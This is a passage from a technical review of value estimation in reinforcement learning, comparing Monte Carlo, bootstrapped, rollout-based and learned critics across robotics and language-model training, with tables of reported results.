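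The consistency measure was whether predictions rose during expert demonstrations and fell when the same demonstrations ran backwards. The squared error, on which Monte Carlo did slightly better, was calculated from only the last prediction of each attempt. Both methods train on the actual outcome at that point, so the squared error is almost no evidence of how accurate predictions are halfway through. One could test those predictions by restarting the simulator from intermediate positions and counting how many attempts succeed, as Li and colleagues did for partly written mathematical answers. Without that test, we know only that the bootstrapped predictions follow the course of an attempt better, not that the probabilities are right.

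Wang and colleagues compared their liveness method, which corrects for attempts cut off by a time limit, with one-step TD and two kinds of Monte Carlo regression, one with RECAP's 201 bins. They converted each prediction into a number of steps to success. The first figure in each cell is the share of frames near the end of successful attempts where the predicted number was small enough. The second is the share of frames from timed-out attempts where the prediction was more steps than the task normally takes.

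| Value function | Pick and place | Peg insertion | Cloth folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 70%, 100% | 56%, 93% | 20%, 99% |
| Monte Carlo, 201 bins | 67%, 97% | 52%, 92% | 24%, 95% |
| One-step TD | 77%, 100% | 59%, 93% | 24%, 6% |
| Liveness | 98%, 92% | 73%, 89% | 64%, 92% |

The liveness method had the best average of the two figures on every task. It recognised many more successes but was somewhat more optimistic about timed-out attempts. The second figure counts all such optimism as a mistake, even when the robot would have finished with a little more time, so it favours the pessimism the method is meant to remove.

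TD was slightly better than Monte Carlo on the two simulated tasks. In pick and place, it recognised about as many successes after training on 150 attempts as Monte Carlo did after 200. The bins didn't help Monte Carlo on either task, so they probably don't explain why RECAP was reliable, although these networks and datasets were far smaller than RECAP's.

On the real cloth task, TD failed in all five training runs, predicting a quick success for nearly every frame of the timed-out attempts. The settings may be to blame, rather than unstable bootstrapping. TD used a discount factor of 0.99 on this task, so the discounted sum of a penalty of 1 per step could never exceed 100, which was also the threshold in steps for recognising a timeout. On the simulated tasks, the sums could reach 1,000 and 200, with thresholds of 200 and 100 respectively. TD may therefore have had almost no room to predict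 a long delay on the cloth task, depending on how the researchers converted discounted values into steps. The Monte Carlo critics avoided this problem because they had one fewer setting to get wrong, which is an advantage of sorts.

Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-ValueRL*, argue for checking a critic like this before training a robot with it. They test whether its values put the stages of a task in the right order and distinguish good actions from nearby bad ones. Robots did better when the critic did well on these checks. Their own critic learns from labels of progress through the task, so their results aren't evidence for either Monte Carlo or bootstrapping over the other.

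A team can also keep its values up to date by collecting new attempts with the latest policy, whichever target it uses. Wu and colleagues tested this on two real-world tasks, picking a carrot off a moving conveyor and stacking one shuttlecock on another. For each task, they trained a success predictor on 50 attempts by the first policy, used it to improve the policy, collected 50 more attempts, and then updated both the predictor and the policy. For comparison, they trained another predictor once on all 100 attempts. Policies trained with the updated predictor succeeded in 42 and 43 of 50 attempts on the two tasks, compared with 36 and 39 for those trained with the other predictor. The combined success rates were 85% and 75%, a difference of 10 points with a standard error of nearly 6.

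## Language models with rollouts from intermediate steps and with value networks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. An evaluator can restore any earlier state by feeding the saved text back in, whereas a robot can't be returned to the exact moment before it dropped a shirt. The model can then continue from that text a hundred times, and the share of continuations that end correctly estimates the value of that state.

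The current policy produces these rollouts, so they have no coverage problem, and their main drawback is the computation they require. Every new continuation needs its own reward, however, so this is not evaluation from a fixed log. A program can score a maths answer by checking it against a known solution, but if the reward is a customer's rating, the evaluator has ratings only for the responses in the log.

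Agents that act in live systems are harder to restart from an intermediate step, because saved text restores what the model has seen but not the state of its environment. Researchers can reset a simulated shop by reloading a copy of its database, but they can't take back an email that an agent has sent from a real one.

### Nine rollouts against a value network

Most of this research concerns training, where the algorithm must assign credit to the parts of an answer. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training method, uses a value network for this. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) instead samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

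*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) keeps PPO but replaces its value network with rollouts. Each maths solution is divided into steps, and the model generates nine continuations from each step. Only the final answer earns a reward, so the advantage of a step is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it.

To check the value estimates, they generated 256 continuations from each step and treated the average result as the true value. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the value network of a 7-billion-parameter model was inaccurate at first but eventually came within 0.05 of the true value on about 65% of steps. Estimates from nine rollouts were that close on 70% to 90% of steps throughout training.

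That is surprisingly good for nine rollouts. The average of $K$ rollouts from a point with success rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$:

| Rollouts | Standard error at 0.5 | Chance of being within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 73% |
| 256 | 0.03 | 88% |

The average of nine rollouts can never be within 0.05 of a true success rate of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy of these averages therefore comes mostly from steps where the model almost always succeeds or fails. For example, at a success rate of 0.99, all nine rollouts succeed 91% of the time. The reference values are also noisy, so at a true rate of 0.5, even a perfect critic would be counted as wrong about 12% of the time.

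In backgammon and robot grasping, biased values often still rank actions correctly. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models by sampling five possible next steps from the same point and checking which one each method rated highest. The value network did little better than chance for most of training, while the rollouts usually identified the best step.

Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, did not reveal this. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for, and the value networks scored well, at 0.7 to 0.9. But a critic can score that high without reading the solution at all. If a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a critic that predicts those two rates at every step has an explained variance of 0.81.

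The value network was trained on full returns, so its errors don't come from bootstrapping, and the comparison is between regression on Monte Carlo returns and fresh rollouts. The network's errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied. The rollouts' errors shrank, since the outcome is usually settled by then.

The value network for the 7-billion-parameter model and its optimiser needed 112 GB of GPU memory. Rollouts avoid that, but they made each training iteration up to twice as slow for this model and up to five times as slow for one with 1.1 billion parameters. Training with rollouts still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times faster for the larger model and about 3 times faster for the smaller one, because it needed far fewer iterations.

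The saving depends on answers being fairly short. If a solution has ten equal steps, nine rollouts from the start of each step produce as much text as about 50 complete solutions. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total, because there are twice as many starting points and, on average, twice as much text to generate from each.

### Critics for long reasoning

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, so a value network that needs only one pass over the text is attractive again. But Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that ordinary PPO failed badly on long CoTs. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and the scores fell.

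They attribute the problem to the critic, partly because of how it is initialised. Engineers often initialise it from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The predicted value then rises as the text gets longer, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, so each token appears to have improved the answer. This error adds up most for early tokens, and training pushes the model towards shorter answers.

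The training targets cause a second problem. PPO commonly uses the λ-return with λ set to 0.95, so the final result has a weight of about 0.006 in the target for a token 100 places before the end, and practically none for a token 1,000 places before the end. Nearly all of the target for these tokens is the critic's own prediction. The reward moves back roughly 20 tokens at a time, compared with one square per episode in the corridor, but answers may be thousands of tokens long.

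VC-PPO first trains the critic on full returns from a fixed policy. While the policy learns, the method still trains the critic on full returns but computes the policy's advantages with a λ below 1. It was tested with a 32-billion-parameter model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Training method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ settings | 29.4% |
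| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the full-return targets. The second row's scores on AIME and a set of science questions match those of a run that used λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. If they are the same run, the rise from 5.6% to 29.4% reflects both the critic's early training and its full-return targets. The further rise to 41.9% would then come from less noisy advantages in the policy's updates, and no run would isolate the effect of bootstrapping the critic.

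The comparison of λ settings for the policy is clearer. With the critic trained on full returns throughout, the score was 41.3% at λ = 0.95 and 41.9% at λ = 0.99, but only 29.4% at λ = 1. Regression averages over the noise in the critic's targets, whereas noise in the advantages directly affects the policy's updates. Full returns therefore worked well for training the critic, but some bootstrapping still helped when using that critic to assign credit.

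Training on full returns doesn't guarantee a good critic either. In another test, the model scored 30.1% with 100 steps of initial critic training, compared with 20.6% with 50 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longer training caused overfitting. Li and colleagues' critic also learned from final results, yet its predictions were nearly flat. The VC-PPO scores measure the finished model, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the critic's values are.

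*VAPO* (2025), a successor to VC-PPO, keeps the initial critic training and the full-return targets. It also adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). With a fixed λ of 0.95, an advantage depends mostly on the next 20 or so tokens, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000.

### Spending rollouts where the critic is likely to be wrong

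An agent that searches documents or repairs software may make hundreds of tool calls in one attempt, which makes each rollout expensive. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, train a critic and use a limited number of rollouts to correct it. Their estimate for a state with $n$ continuations is

$$\tilde V = \frac{V + n\bar G}{1+n},$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\bar G$ is the average value observed from the continuations. The prediction counts as much as one rollout. If the critic predicts 0.2 and two out of three continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.55.

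When a continuation passes through another saved state, $\bar G$ uses the corrected estimate for that state instead of the final result. The algorithm chooses where to branch, so a plain average of all the results below a state would overweight the branches it explored most. The critic learns from $\bar G$, so its targets are partly bootstrapped.

The next rollout goes to the state where it should reduce the squared error most. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 for each of two states, and the only rollout so far from the first state succeeded while the only one from the second failed. By the formula, another rollout from the second state is about 16 times more useful than another from the first.

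FOCUS needs states it can restore. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary to save space, and FOCUS branches at those points. The test tasks were answering legal questions, searching a fixed collection of documents, and finding the code responsible for a software issue. These tasks don't change anything outside the experiment, so restoring a state is much easier than it would be for an agent that issues refunds.

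With a 9-billion-parameter model and the same budget for generating text, FOCUS answered 55.4% of the search questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for GRPO and 46.6% for VinePPO. The 90% interval for its lead over GRPO is 2.4 to 12.1 points. On the legal questions, FOCUS scored 56.5%, GRPO 52.4% and VinePPO 49.4%. With a 27-billion-parameter model, tested only on the legal questions, the lead over GRPO fell to 2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

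VinePPO was at a disadvantage because it had only one continuation per saved state, so its estimates had a standard error of up to 0.5. Nine continuations per state would have made the estimates more precise but left much less of the budget for new questions.

Most of the gain on the legal questions seems to come from the choice of where to branch. Branching from random states scored 52.7%, about the same as GRPO. TRACE, a rule that favours states likely to lead to both successes and failures, scored 55.9%, so there is little evidence that FOCUS's particular formula is better. The matched budget also excludes the critic, which used one GPU in addition to the six to eight for training and rollouts.

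### Rolling out a random player

*ProAct* makes Monte Carlo much faster by leaving the language model out of the rollouts. Its 4-billion-parameter model takes 3 to 6 seconds to choose a move in 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. At that speed, a thousand rollouts of 500 moves each, run one after another, would take at least 17 days. A player that moves at random can finish more than a thousand games in under three seconds.

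The average over those games is precise, but like AlphaGo's fast rollouts, it estimates a board's value to a different player. The estimate is still useful if boards that are good for a random player also tend to be good for the model. That is plausible in 2048, where empty squares help almost any player, but less so in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, because a random player will rarely make the careful sequence of pushes needed to take advantage of a good position.

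Adding the random rollouts to PPO and GRPO still improved the results in both games. Sokoban gives a point for each box that reaches a target, so the random player could earn points without finishing the level. The PPO version also averages the rollout estimate with a learned critic's prediction, so it doesn't rely entirely on the random player.

### Model judges and written critiques

Another way to avoid rollouts is to have a second language model judge each action. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The second model labels each search good or bad, given the correct answer and everything the agent did afterwards.

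They compared several judges with rollouts on 20 attempts, using labels from 12 human evaluators as the standard. The rollout method continued the attempt ten times from each action and averaged the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as the rollouts, while a 30-billion-parameter judge did better. Giving every search in an attempt the attempt's final result was the least accurate method.

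This test measures agreement with people rather than the accuracy of value estimates. A search that repeats an earlier one may leave the chance of a correct answer unchanged, in which case rollouts would correctly give it an advantage of about zero. The judges are instructed to label such a search bad, and a human evaluator may well do the same. The sample is also small, at no more than 80 searches (20 attempts with at most four searches each).

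Judging added little to training time. A training step for a 7-billion-parameter agent on eight H100 GPUs took 115 seconds without a judge, 111 with a judge of the same size and 141 with the larger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller judge saved time by discouraging redundant searches.

A critic can also explain its prediction in words. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to describe what is likely to happen after an action. The training target combines one observed step with the model's own description of what will follow, which is bootstrapping with text instead of numbers. Another model converted each critique into a probability of success so that this critic could be compared with a numerical one. The table shows explained variance on simulated customer service conversations.

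| Critic | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical, Monte Carlo regression | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Written, bootstrapped | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Written, untrained | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The trained critics learned from 1,280 retail conversations, and the test used 100 held-out ones. Monte Carlo regression did best, but the comparison favours it because its training minimised the same kind of error that the test measures, while the written critiques had to pass through another model first. The gap was also much smaller on airline conversations, which neither critic had trained on.

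The less accurate critic still produced the better agent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent trained on written critiques completed 42% of retail tasks, compared with 31% for PPO, which learned its value function from Monte Carlo returns. The advantage came from using the critiques to revise actions. When Hong and colleagues used written values only to pick the best of several proposed actions, the success rate was 29%. Explained variance measures how well a critic predicts, not how much its critiques help by suggesting better actions.

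### When only the logged responses have rewards

All of these methods need a reward for each new attempt, or a judge's score in its place. A company with a log of customer ratings can generate new responses, but it can't ask last month's customers to rate them. Reweighting the old ratings is difficult because a response is a long sequence of actions. If the probability ratio between two models has a mean square of only 1.02 at each token, the mean squared weight of a 500-token response is about 20,000, as bad as in the earlier 20-step example. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

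*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses human ratings of an old model's responses to evaluate a new model without importance ratios. Language models first grade the new responses. The method then estimates the graders' average error from the rated old responses, giving more weight to those that are closer in meaning to the new ones. In a simulation, it had a lower error than importance sampling or a doubly robust estimator as the two models' responses became less alike. The method assumes that similar responses have similar grading errors. This assumption may fail in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution can differ by one digit.

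The problem is much easier when the new policy is best-of-N, which samples $N$ responses from the same model and returns the one a scoring model rates highest. The evaluator needs to find the $N$ that gives the best results, but can't do so from the scores alone. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score of the chosen response kept rising as $N$ grew, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

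Their solution is to calculate the importance weight from a response's rank. Suppose that a logged response scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the model's responses to the same prompt. For best-of-N to choose it, it has to appear in one of $N$ places and the other $N-1$ responses have to score lower. If exact repeats and ties are negligible, its weight is therefore

$$w = N F^{N-1}.$$

With $N = 4$, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 2.9 and a median one has a weight of 0.5. The weight can't exceed $N$, however many tokens the response contains. Its mean square is $N^2/(2N-1)$, which gives these effective sample sizes for a log of 10,000 responses:

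| N | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 4,375 |
| 16 | 1,211 |
| 64 | 310 |

The evaluator estimates each rank by generating a pool of responses to the logged prompt and scoring them. The same pool works for every value of $N$ up to its size, and customers don't have to rate the new responses. The evaluator also needs access to the model that produced the log, and that model must be unchanged.

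Schweisthal and colleagues use these weights in a doubly robust estimator. Suppose a customer gave the response at the 90th percentile a rating of 1, its predicted rating was 0.7, and the predicted rating for best-of-4 on that prompt is 0.75. The prompt contributes 0.75 + 2.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.62 to the average. One contribution can exceed the highest possible rating, but the average is still unbiased if the weights are accurate.

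The evaluator can choose the $N$ with the highest estimate. A more cautious evaluator computes a confidence interval for each $N$'s improvement over a single response, widens the intervals to allow for comparing several values of $N$, and picks the $N$ with the highest lower limit. If no lower limit is above zero, the company keeps delivering a single response. Larger values of $N$ have smaller effective sample sizes and usually wider intervals, so they need a larger estimated improvement to be chosen.
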